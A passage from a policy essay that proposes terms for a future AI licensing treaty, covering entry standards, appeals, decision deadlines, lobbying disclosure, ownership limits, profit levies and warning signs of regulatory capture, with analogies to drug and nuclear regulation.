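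The licensing body should publish the entry standard by 2036, because applicants may need four years to redesign their data centres. It should announce which skills it will test and what counts as a pass, but keep the questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them.

A standard from 2036 may not cover a danger discovered in 2038, so the licensing body must be able to make urgent changes. Each change should bind all licensees on the same day, and applicants should get more time if it makes them late. Drug law similarly lets a first challenger keep its exclusivity after failing to get at least tentative approval within 30 months, if a change in the FDA's requirements caused the delay. For years, the FDA applied this rule even when the change was only one of several causes. In the rifaximin case, according to Dickos and colleagues, the court ruled that the company must show it would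 have met the deadline without the change. An AI treaty should specify in advance which test of causation applies.

The treaty should ban any requirement that a developer must already have a licence to meet, so that licensees cannot propose tests that only they can pass.

A refused applicant should get written reasons that list each test it failed and explain how to fix the failure. It could then appeal to people who had no part in the original decision. Appeals take time, and the judges would have to hear security evidence in private.

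A deadline for decisions is useful only if missing it has consequences. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Vanda Urges FDA to Withdraw FY 2027 Proposal Extending Drug Review Timelines* reports a drug company's complaint that FDA reviews of new medicines typically take 10 to 12 months, despite a legal limit of 180 days. The US government has proposed removing the limit. Any AI licence application still undecided after six months could go to the appeal judges, who would set a timetable. Approving it automatically would be reckless. Officials might keep pausing the deadline by asking for more documents, so the rules should allow only one such pause.

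### Lobbying, ownership and profits

Disclosure rules can reveal lobbying without forbidding it. Since 2004, American drug companies have had to file certain patent settlements with the FTC, whose staff learned from these filings that companies were switching from cash payments to subtler favours. In 2018, Congress extended the rule to side agreements made within 30 days of a settlement. But FTC staff did not publish their reports on fiscal years 2018 to 2021 until January 2025. With a similar delay, reports on lobbying over an opening planned for 2040 would come much too late.

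Licences could require AI developers to report, within a week, every meeting with officials, every draft rule they supplied, and every payment to a researcher or campaign group working on licensing. The licensing body would publish the reports in a register each month. The paperwork would be harder for small applicants than for large licensees. The rule might also make employees hesitate to warn officials of a danger, so private safety warnings should be exempt. A licensee could also ask its government to lobby for it, so the register should include requests from diplomats about particular applicants.

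Limits on ownership would stop licensees from removing competitors by buying them. Even a shared investor can weaken competition. If one fund owned 10% of Aster and 10% of each of the four licensees, Aster's entry in the Cournot example would earn the fund $69 million a year through Aster but cost it $122 million through the licensees, a net loss of $53 million a year.

The treaty could ban mergers among licensees and applicants, and stop any investor from owning more than 5% of two of them. This would keep out some large investment funds and cloud companies that could pay for new data centres. A failing licensee would also have few potential buyers, though it could still sell to a vetted company with no stake in a competitor. Investors could get round the limit with loans, supply contracts or promises of future revenue, so inspectors would have to count these as well.

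The treaty should also ban paying applicants to delay or withdraw their applications. The penalty could follow U.S. reactor law. Under the U.S. Code's *Antitrust provisions governing licenses*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may suspend or revoke a licence if a court finds that its holder broke competition law in the licensed activity.

A levy could take away the extra profit that licensees make because there are so few of them. The simplest kind would apply only while the general opening was late. In the Cournot example, the opening would cut each licensee's profit by 83%, so an 83% levy on profits during a postponement would remove the whole gain from delay. With a 50% levy, the four licensees together would still gain $1.3 billion from a year's delay.

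In practice, nobody would know the right rate, and a levy that was too high could force licensees to cut safety spending. Licensees could also hide profits by overpaying a related company for chips or computing time. The licensing body should not keep the money, because then it too would gain from delay. It could pass the money to a separate fund that pays for applicants' supervised trials and security work.

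### Signs that the field is closing

Even with all these terms, licensees might gradually win over the officials who apply them. Member states could appoint an outside reviewer to check for this every year, starting well before 2040. Figures alone would seldom show whether it had happened, because there are so few developers. Suppose the licensing body refuses five of seven newcomers and renews all four existing licences. If officials had chosen the five refusals at random from the eleven applications, there would still be a 4.5% chance that all five would fall on newcomers. Officials might also have refused the newcomers because they were worse than the existing licensees.

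The reviewer could learn more by having a separate team of inspectors reassess some applications without knowing who submitted them. The team could also judge the four licensees' original 2035 applications by the current standard. If all four would now fail, either the dangers have grown or the entry requirements have risen for another reason, and the licensing body should have to explain which.

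The levels in the table are invented starting points for an investigation.

| Warning sign | Level that should prompt an investigation | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | The licensing body refuses most newcomers but renews every licence | Newcomers have less experience |
| Processing time | Newcomers wait more than a year, or twice as long as licensees seeking renewal | Their designs are unfamiliar |
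| Entry requirements | Officials add a requirement that inspectors have not applied to licensees | Licensees have already shown that they meet it |
| Staff movement | More than a quarter of senior officials came from a licensee, or left for one, within three years | Few other people have the skills |
| Origin of the rules | More than half of a new rule's wording comes from licensees | They described a real danger clearly |
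| Withdrawn applications | An applicant withdraws and signs a contract with a licensee within a year | It found a better business |
| Postponements | The panel objects twice on the same evidence | The repair is taking longer than expected |
| Profits | Licensees' profit margins rise for two years while computing gets cheaper | Demand has grown faster than the supply of chips |
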